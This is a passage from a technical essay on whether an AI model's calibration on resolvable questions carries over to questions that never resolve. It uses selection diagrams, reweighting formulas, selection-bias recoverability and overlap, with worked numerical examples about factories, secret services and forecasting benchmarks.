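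| Domain | True (resolvable) | Share of resolvable statements | Share of unresolvable statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback | 82% | 90% | 20% |
| No direct feedback | 62% | 10% | 80% |

In the source, 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 62% = 80% of these statements are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated when it reports 80%. In the target, the formula gives 0.2 × 82% + 0.8 × 62% = 66%. The model and its reliability within each domain are the same, but about a third of the unresolvable statements it rates at 80% are false.

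As in the cholesterol example, the weights have to be the shares within the relevant group, here the questions with that report. If 40% of all unresolvable questions come from domains with feedback, an analyst who used that overall mix would get 70% instead of 66%.

People may also disagree about which unresolvable questions the model will face. *From Subgroups to Population Composition* (2026) describes how to handle this for causal effects by estimating the average effect in hypothetical populations with different proportions of some group. Here, the share of true statements is 62% plus 20 percentage points times the share of questions from domains with feedback, so it would reach 75% only if 65% of the questions came from such domains.

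The transported figure is less precise than the original. If the source contains 400 statements rated at 80%, only 40 come from domains without feedback, so the 62% estimated from them has a standard error of about eight points. Because that estimate gets most of the weight in the target, the transported 66% has a standard error of about six points, compared with two for the source's 80%. Adding more covariates would make the independence assumption more plausible, but it would also divide those 40 statements into smaller groups.

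A larger sample does not help justify the assumption itself. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, study clinical predictions with the same pattern of missing data and call the corresponding assumption untestable and, in many applications, uncertain or even controversial. A hospital could at least follow up a few patients in the target population. In the example above, the 62% comes from questions that lacked direct feedback but did resolve. If such questions tend to be easier than those that never resolve, the true figure for the target is below 66%.

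### When no reweighting is necessary

Let X stand for everything the model takes into account about a question, and suppose that its report is exactly P(Y=1 | X), the share of true statements in the source among those with the same X. If this conditional probability is the same in the target, then, with E* for an average over the target,

P*(Y=1 | q) = E*[P*(Y=1 | X) | Q=q] = E*[P(Y=1 | X) | Q=q]

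= E*[Q | Q=q] = q

The first line uses the invariance of the conditional probability, and the second uses the assumption about the report. Such a model stays calibrated no matter how the mix of questions changes, if X includes everything relevant to the answer that differs between the populations.

A good calibration curve doesn't show that a model reports P(Y=1 | X) with the domain included in X. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated at 80% in the source, but it gives the same report for statements that are true 82% of the time and statements that are true 62% of the time, which a model that accounted for domain would not do. To detect the problem, an analyst would have to split the source record by domain.

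### Transporting a predictor or its performance

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) separates adapting a prediction model to the target from estimating how well a given model will perform there. In the example, someone who asks about a minister's motives knows that the domain has no direct feedback and can replace the model's 80% with 62%. The mix of other questions in the target doesn't affect this correction. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025), which predicts students' outcomes, likewise notes that reweighting has no direct benefit for an individual's prediction when that individual's covariates are known. The 66% is a measure of performance, useful to someone who has to decide in advance whether to act on every report of 80%, whatever the domain.

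Steingrimsson and his co-authors focus on the mean squared error, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the Brier score. They assume overlap, and they assume that Y is independent of the population given all the covariates X. The error in the target is then the source's error at each value of X, averaged over the target's distribution of X. An equivalent method weights each scored prediction by the odds that a case with its covariates belongs to the target. Neither method requires the prediction model to be correct. This also helps with calibration, because the formula applies just as well to an overconfident model.

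They introduce the term prediction error modifier for a covariate that is associated with the size of a model's errors. When such a covariate has a different distribution in the target, performance can change a great deal even if the relation between covariates and outcome stays the same. Feedback is a prediction error modifier in the example, because the mean squared error of a report of 80% is 0.148 in domains with feedback and 0.268 in the others. The average is therefore 0.160 in the source and 0.244 in the target, barely better than the 0.25 from always reporting 50%.

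Whether a covariate is a prediction error modifier depends on the measure of error. Suppose a model reports 95% for claims about chemistry and 50% for claims about coin tosses, and is calibrated on both. Its mean squared error is about 0.05 for chemistry and 0.25 for coin tosses, so subject modifies the squared error. A target with more coin tosses would give a worse Brier score, but the calibration curve would not change. A covariate matters for the curve only if the share of true statements varies with it among statements with the same report.

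Steingrimsson and his co-authors also show that, for outcomes measured on a scale, the two tasks can require different assumptions. A correctly specified model that predicts average house prices can be used in a second city if the average price for each type of house is the same there. Its squared error also depends on how widely prices vary around those averages, which may differ between the cities. This problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no questions, because the probability that Y = 1 determines the whole distribution.

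*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several other measures and applies them to data from two large trials of lung cancer screening. One of these measures, the positive predictive value, is close to a calibration curve. It is the share of positive cases among those with predictions above a cut-off. Because it merges every row of a calibration table above the cut-off, it is more sensitive to the population than the curve is. In the record of 1,000 statements, 82.2% of those rated above 75% are true. If the 80% and 95% rows swapped sizes, this would rise to 88.8%, although the share of true statements in each row would be the same.

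A good record in more than one population doesn't settle whether performance will carry over. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct an artificial example with two sources and a target. Ten yes-or-no causes determine the outcome, but a hidden disturbance reverses it 20% of the time. A clue indicates whether the disturbance occurred. It is nearly always right in the sources but no better than a coin toss in the target. Another variable is a consequence of the outcome and usually has the same value. Three classifiers use different parts of this information:

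| Classifier predicts from | Errors in source 1 | Errors in source 2 | Errors in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and the clue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The consequence | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier with the best record in both sources is useless in the target, while one that ignores the causes does well in all three populations. The causes produce the outcome in the same way in each population, so the diagram has no S-node at Y. It does have one at the clue, which is a collider on the path S → clue ← disturbance → Y. Conditioning on the clue opens the path and makes Y depend on the population. Leaving out the S-node at Y is therefore not enough to justify the transport formula for calibration, which also conditions on Q. If the model's reports rely on clues that are less reliable for unresolvable questions, the calibration curve can shift even though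 the true answers come about in the same way.

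## What would a selection diagram for resolvable and unresolvable questions look like?

Researchers have already applied selection diagrams to prediction. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) uses them for predictive models when nobody has data from the target, and *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives a graphical test of whether a conditional distribution stays the same when particular mechanisms change. But there appears to be no published diagram for resolvable and unresolvable questions. The diagram below is constructed from Pearl and Bareinboim's definitions, and a reader may have good reasons to add or remove arrows.

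The closest published graph is in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021), which considers a classifier that predicts lung cancer in several hospitals. The classifier can use causes of the disease, such as smoking; effects that look the same in every hospital, such as infections visible on an X-ray; and features that vary between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays. Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier is calibrated in every hospital, after at most one shared correction, exactly when the outcome is independent of the hospital given the classifier's report. For two populations of questions, the condition is that the outcome Y is independent of the population S given the report Q.

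### The variables and the arrows

The unit is a single question, phrased as a statement that is true or false. Take statements of the form "this factory discharged solvent into the river". Some of the factories are still standing, and next year inspectors will dig up the river bank and find out. The others were demolished decades ago and the river has since changed course, so nobody ever will. An analyst wants to use a model's record on the standing factories to judge its reports on the demolished ones. The diagram has five variables:

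- C, the content: what the statement asserts, about what sort of thing, and how specifically. Here it might record whether the factory was a tannery or a paint works.
- Y, the true answer.
- E, the direct evidence available when the model makes its report, such as water samples. The inspectors' findings are not part of E, because they arrive later.
- T, the testimony available at that time, such as what managers and neighbours say.
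- Q, the probability that the model reports.

C has arrows to all the other variables, because tanneries and paint works differ in how often they discharge solvent, which samples people take and who talks about them, and because the model reads the statement itself. Y has arrows to E and T, because a discharge leaves traces and people notice it. E and T have arrows to Q.

The missing arrows are assumptions too. Y has no arrow to Q, so the answer can affect the report only through the content and the evidence. Q has no outgoing arrows, which assumes that reports do not change the facts or what people say about them. Witnesses have often seen some of the direct evidence, so one could reasonably add an arrow from E to T, but this would not change which single S-nodes permit transport.

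The diagram separates evidence from testimony because the two can change for different reasons, and because the Scientist AI design treats them differently. Bengio and colleagues would label each item in the predictor's training data as either a direct observation or an agent's claim, and would label most ordinary sources as claims. The diagram leaves out R, the variable for whether a question resolves, on the assumption, for now, that the answer itself doesn't affect resolution.

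### One S-node at a time

The transport formula requires Y to be independent of S given the report and some set of recorded covariates. An invented example helps show when this holds. In the source, half of the statements are true, and the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases, whether the statement is true or false. The model reports 80% when the evidence points to a discharge and 20% when it doesn't, so it is perfectly calibrated. The target differs from the source in one mechanism.

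**Content (S → C).** Most of the standing factories may be paint works and most of the demolished ones tanneries. The path S → C → Y is open, so the curve can change. This explains the fall from 80% to 66% in the earlier example, where more of the target's questions came from domains without direct feedback. Conditioning on C blocks every path from S to Y, because each leaves C along an outgoing arrow. The curve for each kind of factory then carries over, and the transport formula reweights the kinds.

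In practice, resolvable and unresolvable questions differ systematically in content. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for deciding whether a forecasting question can resolve clearly. The question should define its key terms, give every date with a year and a time zone, and make clear whether a threshold means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%". It would be hard to write a question about Constantine's private beliefs that meets most of these requirements.

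To correct for such differences, an analyst needs calibration data for each kind of content. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) collects such data by testing language models on 150 forecasting questions, split equally among categories. Its measures include expected calibration error, the average gap between reported probability and actual frequency. The equal split makes categories easier to compare, but a figure pooled across them reflects an artificial mix. Dividing 150 questions by category and then by reported probability also leaves few in each group.

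*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives a more optimistic result for medical predictions. If a model predicts an outcome from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol, and is perfectly calibrated, it stays perfectly calibrated when the mix of patients changes. This is correct if the prediction equals P(Y=1 | X) for every patient, and the paper's simulation measures calibration error by that standard. But a good calibration curve does not establish that the prediction is right for every patient, as the two-domain example showed.

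Wald and colleagues skip the same difficulty in an appendix, where they claim that Y is independent of the environment given any summary of the features that leaves out the unstable ones. If the environment also changes the causes of Y, conditioning on a summary as coarse as a single probability may not block the path from the environment to Y through those causes.

**The answer (S → Y).** Solvents may have been rare when the demolished factories operated, so that only 20% of the target's statements are true. Of every 1,000 statements, the model would then rate 160 of the 200 true ones and 160 of the 800 false ones at 80%, so only half of the statements with that rating would be true.

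No covariate can block an arrow that runs directly from S to Y. Wald and colleagues exclude this arrow from their graph because it would let the relation between features and outcome differ arbitrarily in a new environment. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) lists the variables that a published method could rely on under different shifts. The list is empty when the shift is in the outcome itself, whether the model predicts from causes or from effects.

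Adding the factory's age to C could turn this into a difference in content. But overlap fails if all the standing factories are new and all the demolished ones are old, because then no statement in the source has the same content as one in the target. In general, a coarse description of content leaves differences that require an S-node at Y, while a very fine one describes questions that never resolve.

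One method of correction does not rely on covariates. If Y is the only variable with an S-node, then among statements with the same content, the model gives each report to true statements at the same rate in the target as in the source, and the same holds for false statements. van Amsterdam makes the corresponding point about diagnosis. When only the frequency of a disease changes, a model separates the sick from the healthy as well as before but is no longer calibrated. Suppose that all the factories in the example are tanneries and the model rates 32% of the target's statements at 80%. If p is the share that are true, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.32, which gives p = 20%, and the analyst can correct the curve without knowing any of the answers. With several kinds of factory, the analyst would repeat the calculation for each kind. But the calculation is valid only if the evidence is related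 to the truth in the same way in both populations. Demolished factories probably left different samples and different witnesses, and either difference could also explain the 32%.

**Direct evidence (S → E).** Now suppose that the samples from the demolished factories come from a cruder test, which is right in only 60% of cases. Half of the target's statements are still true, since the quality of a test doesn't affect what a factory did. But only 60% of the statements that the model rates at 80% are true.

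E is a collider on the path S → E ← Y, and the report is an effect of E, so conditioning on the report opens the path. Conditioning on the test results as well does not close it, because they are the collider itself. A positive result makes a discharge 80% likely in the source and 60% likely in the target.

A model that ignored E would avoid the problem. Wald and colleagues propose training classifiers to be calibrated in many environments at once, and prove for some simple linear models that this forces the classifier to discard the unstable features. A world model is less free to discard such features, because without direct evidence it would have to rely on testimony.

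**Testimony (S → T).** Managers of a standing factory know that next year's dig may expose a lie, while managers of a demolished one can safely deny everything. If all managers of demolished factories do so, their denials carry no information. When the model has no other evidence and reports 20% because of such a denial, half of the statements are true. The path S → T ← Y has the same form as the path through E, and recording what people said fails for the same reason.

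**The report (S → Q).** Q needs an S-node because the analyst records only a summary of what the model reads, such as "tannery". The rest of the wording becomes part of Q's unmodelled factors, which may have a different distribution in the target. If C, E and T recorded everything the model reads, the mechanism would be the same in both populations, because the same model answers both sets of questions and a fixed program is a single function of its input.

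This matters because developers can score and correct a model only on questions that resolve. The model may learn to be cautious about statements with a date, a threshold and a named source, like those that pass the checklist, and remain overconfident about the rest. For example, it might report 95% for a vaguely worded statement when it would report 80% for a precise one on the same evidence. Then only 80% of the vaguely worded statements it rates at 95% would be true.

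Conditioning on the report Q opens the path S → Q ← E ← Y, and also conditioning on C does not close it. Conditioning on C, E and T together does close it, but the report then drops out of the transport formula. These three variables are everything the model has to go on, so once they are known the report adds no information about Y, and P(Y=1 | q, c, e, t) equals P(Y=1 | c, e, t). Estimating this probability for every combination of content and evidence would amount to building a second world model.

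The table shows whether Y is independent of S when the analyst conditions on the report and on the variables named at the top of each column:

| S-node at | Difference in the example | Nothing else | C | C, E and T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | More tanneries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Solvents were rarer | No | No | No |
| E | Cruder water tests | No | No | No |
| T | Managers can lie safely | No | No | No |
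| Q | Model corrected only on checkable wording | No | No | Yes |

A "no" means only that the diagram does not guarantee transport. If several variables have S-nodes, one set of covariates must handle all of them, so recording the content is enough only if nothing else differs. Even one S-node at Y, E or T rules out every set in the table.

### When the difference in evidence can be measured

These results may still allow calibration to transfer in some cases, even though the evidence on unresolvable questions is nearly always different. An S-node at E indicates only that the evidence may be produced differently in some unspecified way. Sometimes the analyst knows what the difference is and can record it.

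Suppose that laboratory tests point the right way in 90% of cases and field tests in 60%, in both populations. Two thirds of the samples in the source went to a laboratory, so the source's evidence is right 80% of the time overall. In the target, only one sixth did. Let A be the type of test. The populations now differ in how often people used each type, but a laboratory test is as accurate in one as in the other, so the S-node moves upstream, from E to A:

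S → A → E ← Y

Conditioning on A blocks this path before it reaches the collider, and Y is independent of S given Q, C and A. The formula becomes

P*(Y=1 | q) = Σ P(Y=1 | q, c, a) P*(c, a | q)

where the sum is over all combinations of content and test type. If the model gives the same reports for both types of test, the share of true statements among those it rates at 80% falls to 1/6 × 90% + 5/6 × 60% = 65%. A model that took the test type into account would report 90% for a positive laboratory result and 60% for a positive field result, and would need no correction.

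*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) contains a short proof of the general point. Let V be a measured variable whose distribution shifts, and let X be features that depend on V and on the outcome. If P(X | Y, V) and P(Y | V) are the same in both populations, then by Bayes' rule

P(Y | X, V) = P(X | Y, V) P(Y | V) / P(X | V)

The denominator, P(X | V), is an average of P(X | Y, V) with weights P(Y | V), so it is also the same in both populations, and so is the left-hand side, P(Y | X, V). P(Y | X) generally differs between the populations because it averages P(Y | X, V) over V with weights that depend on how common each value of V is.

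The same method might work for testimony. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, every recorded claim carries information about its source and date. This could help an analyst estimate whether the speaker expected anyone to be able to check the claim, which is a more useful attribute. Resolvable and unresolvable questions overlap somewhat on this attribute, because people sometimes say things they believe nobody will ever be able to check, and then an archive opens or an inspector digs up the evidence. Such cases are resolvable questions with testimony typical of unresolvable ones, so they are more useful for this purpose than a much larger number of ordinary forecasts.

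Moving the S-node is valid only if the attribute accounts for the whole difference. If the laboratories that tested the old samples were also less careful, "laboratory test" means something different in the two populations. An S-node then remains at E, and the 65% may be wrong. An attribute that captures most of the difference will often improve the estimate, but the diagram doesn't guarantee this. The language example in Los Angeles and New York showed that adjusting for the wrong variable can make an estimate worse.

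### When the authors of the questions know something about the answers

The table permits transport when content is the only difference, but this depends on another assumption, that C and Y have no hidden common cause. People choose which questions to write down, and they may choose partly because of what they know. Let U be the author's knowledge of the events behind the answer. It is linked both to what the statement says and to whether it is true, so the diagram needs the arrows U → C and U → Y. (The second arrow stands for the events themselves, since knowing about a discharge doesn't cause it.)

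A journalist who has seen a leaked document may write, "The tannery on Mill Lane discharged eleven barrels on the night of 3 March." A precise claim from such a person is likely to be true. An equally precise claim about a demolished tannery may come from a novelist. The populations differ in how authors arrive at their content, which puts an S-node at C and produces the path S → C ← U → Y. C is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path. Not conditioning on C leaves the path S → C → Y open. The diagram therefore no longer permits transport, even when only the mechanism for content differs.

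*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens in the data used to test AI forecasters. Because waiting for events takes months or years, some researchers generate questions from news reports about events that have already happened, and give them to a model as if they were still open. News reports mostly describe things that happened, often odd and specific ones. One data set includes the question whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked unless a body had been found there.

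Paleka and colleagues report that even weak classifiers could use such shortcuts to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set correctly. They judge that over 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they admit this is subjective. The set's creators had tried to correct the bias by adding slightly altered questions with the opposite answer. Missing questions are also a problem. When a company closes, journalists stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue two quarters later, which would be zero.

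A model tested on such questions could learn that specific statements are usually true and have an excellent calibration curve. Applying the same rule to a historian's list of specific but unverified stories would make it badly overconfident. Recording U, or keeping only questions whose authors could not have known the answer, fixes this. Questions about the past need more care than forecasts because their authors may already know something about the answer.

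The hidden variable can also be what differs between the populations. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, give the example of panels of people who answer moral questions, such as whether a scientist should test an intelligence drug on a volunteer who might suffer permanent mental impairment. People's moral values affect which questions they respond to and what they answer. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe these values on three axes with three positions each, which makes 27 profiles, and assume that people with the same profile would answer a given question in the same way in every panel. The prediction for question x is then

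P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) P(y | x, u)

The first factor, called abduction, is a guess about who responded, and the second, called deduction, is a prediction of what such a person would say. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people who care only about outcomes would approve the drug test, against 10% of people who think that rules matter in themselves. If the first group makes up three quarters of the respondents in one panel and one quarter in another, approval is 70% in the first panel and 30% in the second. The question is the same and each group reasons the same way in both panels, so there is no S-node at the answer, but P(y | x) still changes.

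More data from the first panel would not determine the two factors separately, because many pairs of factors produce the same 70%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that under further assumptions the source data still limit the possible values of the target's figure, so such cases fall under partial transportability.

### Can one diagram cover history, ethics and physics?

The arrows from Y to E and T fit the factories, because a discharge comes before the samples and the statements about it. They fit most historical questions for the same reason. They are wrong for forecasts, because next month's unemployment rate has no effect on the evidence available today. Something in the present, such as firms' plans to dismiss staff, affects both the evidence and the later rate. Van Amsterdam bases his analysis on a similar division in medicine, where diagnosis infers a cause from its effects and prognosis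 usually predicts an effect from its causes.

For forecasts, one can replace the arrows from Y to E and T with a hidden common cause of all three without changing any entry in the table. A problem arises when the source consists mainly of forecasts and the target consists of historical questions, because their evidence is produced in different ways. A single diagram can include both sets of arrows, but it then needs S-nodes at E and T, which prevent transport. An AI model's score on forecasts, which most people would cite as the record of its calibration, is therefore a poor source for questions about the past.

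For some questions in physics, the source diagram has an arrow from Y to E that the target diagram lacks. For example, whether space continues beyond the region from which light has had time to reach us presumably has a true answer, but nothing out there affects any instrument here. Evidence bears on the question only because the same laws and early conditions shaped both regions. Pearl and Bareinboim allow some differences in structure between the two graphs, but they say that a source with extra arrows needs a more elaborate representation. An analyst could keep the arrow in the target diagram and say that the evidence there happens not to depend on Y, but this again requires an S-node at E.

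Ethics is harder still, because even if moral statements have true answers, it is disputed whether those answers affect anything that people observe or say. If they don't, Y has no arrows to E or T, and moral testimony is associated with moral truth only through the content of the question or through something that shapes both, such as careful reasoning. We could infer very little about such a case from calibration about water samples. The moral panels don't provide the missing evidence either, because there Y is what a person answers, which anyone can find out by asking. Predicting those answers with perfect calibration would not require any information about which of them are right.

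The obvious response is to draw a separate diagram for each class of question. In terms of the earlier refinement, this treats the class as a measured attribute and conditions on it. If historical questions that resolve share their mechanisms with those that don't, differences between history and physics no longer matter.

The main drawback of dividing questions into classes is that each class has less data. If the source has 400 statements rated at 80%, the standard error of the share that are true is two points. With the statements split evenly among ten classes, it is about six points in each. Splitting each class again by three types of evidence raises it to about eleven, which would hardly distinguish a well-calibrated model from a seriously overconfident one. Some classes, perhaps including ethics, will have no resolved questions. The analyst also has to defend the absence of S-nodes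 separately for each class, which takes ten arguments instead of one, although each is likely to be more plausible than a claim about all questions.

There is a compromise between one diagram and ten. Jalaldoust and colleagues give each source population its own list of the mechanisms that may differ from the target's. In one of their examples, the target shares its outcome mechanism with one source and the mechanism for its covariate with another. Something similar might work here, because the diagram, which has no arrow from E to T, implies that

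P*(y, e, t | c) = P*(y | c) P*(e | y, c) P*(t | y, c)

For a medieval murder, an analyst might take the first factor from well-documented killings of the period, the second from archaeologists' experience of which traces survive, and the third from modern trials in which physical evidence later showed who had lied. The analyst could then run the model on each combination of content and evidence, record its reports, and calculate a calibration curve for questions that will never resolve. Each factor would still need its own justification. Taking the third from modern trials, for instance, assumes that a chronicler writing for a patron was about as truthful as a witness under oath.

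## Are unresolvable questions a different population or the filtered remainder of one?

The factory diagram treated the demolished factories as a second population with its own mechanisms. One could also put all the statements about factories into a single pool, where the model reports a probability for each and inspectors then settle only some of them. On this view, the unresolvable questions are the remainder after this filtering, and the analyst's problem is sampling selection bias. Pearl and Bareinboim exclude that problem by confining selection diagrams to "nature-induced, not man-made disparities". But both people and nature affect which questions get resolved, since people decide which archives to open and floods and fires destroy evidence. The direction of the arrows is therefore a better guide than whether a disparity is natural or man-made.

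### How the two graphs differ

An S-node is a cause, so arrows leave it and none enter it. Resolution, R, equals 1 if a question resolves and 0 if it doesn't. It is an effect, so arrows enter it from the properties of the question that make resolution more or less likely. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) draws the same contrast between the nodes for population differences and those for sample selection, but it confusingly uses the letter S for both and calls both graphs selection diagrams.

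The direction of the arrow changes what an analyst can correct. An S-node at the direct evidence E prevented transport whatever the analyst recorded, because E is a collider on the path S → E ← Y. Suppose instead that all the factories are alike, but inspectors are more likely to dig where an early water sample tested positive. The path is then R ← E ← Y, where E is not a collider, so conditioning on the test result blocks it. The analyst needs to record only the test result that prompts a dig, not everything the model reads.

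According to *Generalizing experimental findings*, an algorithm that solves a transport problem also solves a selection problem with the same graph. The two problems differ in the data researchers start with. In a selection problem, every experimental result comes from the selected sample, just as every answer in a calibration record comes from a question with R = 1.

### When resolution depends on content

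Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, give the example of a job training study in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often. Collecting more responses or assigning the training at random doesn't remove the bias, because whether people report depends on the outcome being measured.

They call P(y | x) recoverable if the graph and the selected data together determine its value in the whole population. Their main theorem is that, without outside data, P(y | x) is recoverable if and only if x d-separates the outcome from the selection node. For calibration, x is the report Q, so the resolved questions give the curve for the whole pool exactly when the graph makes Y independent of R given Q. The unresolved questions then have the same curve. If this condition fails, recovering the curve requires more data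 or assumptions.

It does fail if content affects both the answer and resolution, because the path R ← C → Y is open. A second theorem covers this case. Suppose that the analyst knows C for every question in the pool, resolved or not, and that Y is independent of R given Q and C. Then

P(Y=1 | q) = Σ_c P(Y=1 | q, c, R=1) P(c | q)

This is the curve for the whole pool. For the unresolved questions alone, the weights become P(c | q, R = 0), and the result has the same form as the transport formula, with R = 0 in place of the asterisk.

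For example, suppose the model rates 1,000 statements at 50%. Half are about paint works, and 70% of those are true. The other half are about tanneries, and 30% of those are true. Inspectors dig at 80% of the paint works and 20% of the tanneries, regardless of whether the statements about them are true. They settle 500 statements, of which 280 + 30 = 310, or 62%, are true. The remaining 500 consist of 100 about paint works and 400 about tanneries, so the formula gives 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%. This is correct, since 500 of the original 1,000 statements are true, which leaves 500 − 310 = 190 true statements among the remaining 500. An analyst who had drawn an S-node at C would have done the same calculation.

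### When resolution depends on the answer

Statements like "the security service opened this politician's letters in 1962" tend to resolve if they are true and stay open if they are false. If the service did open the letters, a former officer may confess or someone may leak the file. If it didn't, there is no file to leak, and the absence of one proves little because such services destroy their records. The graph therefore has a direct arrow from Y to R, which no covariate can block.

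Suppose again that the model rates 1,000 statements at 50%, and that half are true. True statements resolve with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2:

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Resolved | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Unresolved | 100 | 400 | 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the whole pool, but on the resolved statements it looks badly underconfident. An operator who corrected this by changing every 50% to 80% would worsen its calibration on the unresolved statements, of which only 20% are true.

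An analyst cannot detect this from the resolved statements alone. In a second hypothetical pool, 800 of the 1,000 statements are true, and half of the true statements and half of the false ones resolve. The analyst again sees 500 resolved statements, 400 of them true, but 80% of the unresolved ones are true, compared with 20% in the first pool. Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of models to prove that P(y | x) is not recoverable when the outcome affects selection.

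They note that one quantity does survive, the odds ratio. Suppose that the model also reports 80% and 20% for other statements, that it is calibrated on the whole pool at each value, and that the chances of resolution are still 0.8 and 0.2:

| Reported probability | True (whole pool) | True (resolved) | True (unresolved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 6% |

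The filter multiplies the odds of truth by 4 among the resolved statements and divides them by 4 among the unresolved ones. In every column, the odds at a report of 80% are 16 times the odds at a report of 20%. So the resolved record shows how well the reports separate true statements from false ones, but not how often statements with a given report are true.

Reports on the unresolved statements can supply the missing level. The calculation that corrected the curve for demolished tanneries also works here, but only if the chance of resolution depends on the answer alone. That probably isn't true for secret acts, because an operation that left many traces is likely to get a higher report from the model and is also more likely to become public.

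The bias can also run in the opposite direction. "This species of frog is extinct" resolves when someone finds a living one, so it tends to resolve only if it is false. A record that mixes both kinds of statement can look perfectly calibrated. If half of the 1,000 statements rated at 50% behave like the letters example and half like the frog example, with the probabilities reversed, 50% of the resolved statements are true. Yet the unresolved statements are true 20% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second. An analyst should therefore record which answer, if either, is easier to confirm.

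Something similar happens in tests of AI forecasters. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions that all resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes, since a "no" would have taken until 2036. They find that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set, and at least 10% in another, resolved early in this way. Their main worry is that a model can use the date of the test to deduce the answers. But these questions would distort the calibration curve even if the model made no such deduction.

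They recommend keeping only questions for which the testers could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. This removes the arrow from Y to R in the source, because whether a question enters the record then depends on what it asks, not on its answer. The rule is good for building a record, but it excludes most questions about secret acts, so the analyst has to judge the model on those from its performance on other kinds of question.

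A hidden common cause of Y and R also makes the curve unrecoverable. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* illustrates this with James Heckman's study of women's wages in the 1960s. Researchers could observe a woman's market wage only if she worked, and unmeasured factors affected both what she could earn and the lowest wage she would accept. Heckman's correction assumes linear equations and normally distributed errors, and it's hard to see what would justify equivalent assumptions for historical questions. In a historical case, the common cause might be a government's secretiveness. A secretive government may be more likely both to have opened letters and to have burned its files, even innocent ones. If historians can rate how secretive each government was, the analyst can include the rating in C and block the path.

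### Overlap

The first example had a solution partly because inspectors dug at some tanneries. If they had dug at none, the analyst would have had nothing to replace the 30% with. The graph would look the same, because the arrow C → R shows only that content affects resolution, not whether some kinds of question never resolve. Bareinboim and colleagues' definition of recoverability requires every combination of values to have a positive probability in the selected data, so their verdict that a curve is recoverable already assumes overlap.

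This requirement conflicts with the other one. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes the conflict for studies that compare treated and untreated people. Investigators record many covariates to make it plausible that people with the same covariates are comparable. But the more covariates they record, the closer they come to predicting exactly who gets treated, and then some kinds of people appear in only one group.

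Replace treatment with resolution, and suppose that the model rates 400 statements about secret dealings at 50%. Of these, 100 resolve. An analyst who records only the subject has 100 resolved statements to represent 300 unresolved ones, but a critic points out that dealings with surviving papers may differ from dealings without them. So the analyst records whether papers survive:

| | Resolved | Unresolved |
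|---|---|---|
| Papers survive | 100 | 50 |
| No papers survive | 0 | 250 |

The critic's objection no longer applies, but the record now covers only 50 of the 300 unresolved statements. In the extreme case, a covariate fully determines whether a question resolves. R then doesn't vary once the covariate is fixed, so Y is trivially independent of R. The independence condition holds, but it is useless because no unresolved question has a resolved counterpart.

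An analyst can check overlap without knowing the answers, unlike the independence condition, because everyone can see which questions have resolved. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every kind of case has at least a 5% chance of being in either group, no classifier that reads the covariates can sort cases into the right group more than 95% of the time. A classifier that does better therefore shows that some kinds of case have less than a 5% chance of being in one of the groups. A language model could presumably tell a question about next month's unemployment rate from one about Constantine's beliefs almost every time, so an analyst who uses the full wording as a covariate should expect very little overlap.

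Only one side of the overlap condition matters for calibration. D'Amour and colleagues point out that an estimate for one group requires overlap only where that group has cases. Kinds of question that rarely or never resolve are therefore a problem, but kinds that always resolve are not, since no estimate needs to be transported to them. If 99% of some kind of question stays open, each resolved question has to represent 99 open ones, and one unusual case can change the estimate a lot.

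The usual advice to record more also has exceptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) repeats the argument about overlap with the caveat that an extra covariate can introduce bias, as a collider does. Other covariates reduce overlap without making independence any more plausible. Suppose two similar cities seal their police files for fifty years, and the model makes its reports while both archives are sealed. One archive then burns down and the other opens. Recording the city would destroy overlap, because no question that depends on the burned files can resolve. But if the fire was an accident, it had nothing to do with what the police did, and the analyst can leave the city out. The opened files then show how well the model does on both cities' questions. If officers started the fire to hide their misconduct, whether a question resolves depends on its answer, and the inference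 from one city to the other is no longer valid.

Reweighting is impossible for kinds of question that never resolve. In treatment studies, the same situation also raises a philosophical difficulty. *A First Course in Causal Inference* mentions that it is unclear what it means to ask how a person would have fared under a treatment they could never have received. Unresolvable questions avoid this difficulty because their answers exist whether or not anyone learns them. The analyst lacks only data, and has to extrapolate from other kinds of question or settle for bounds.

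### Choosing between the two representations

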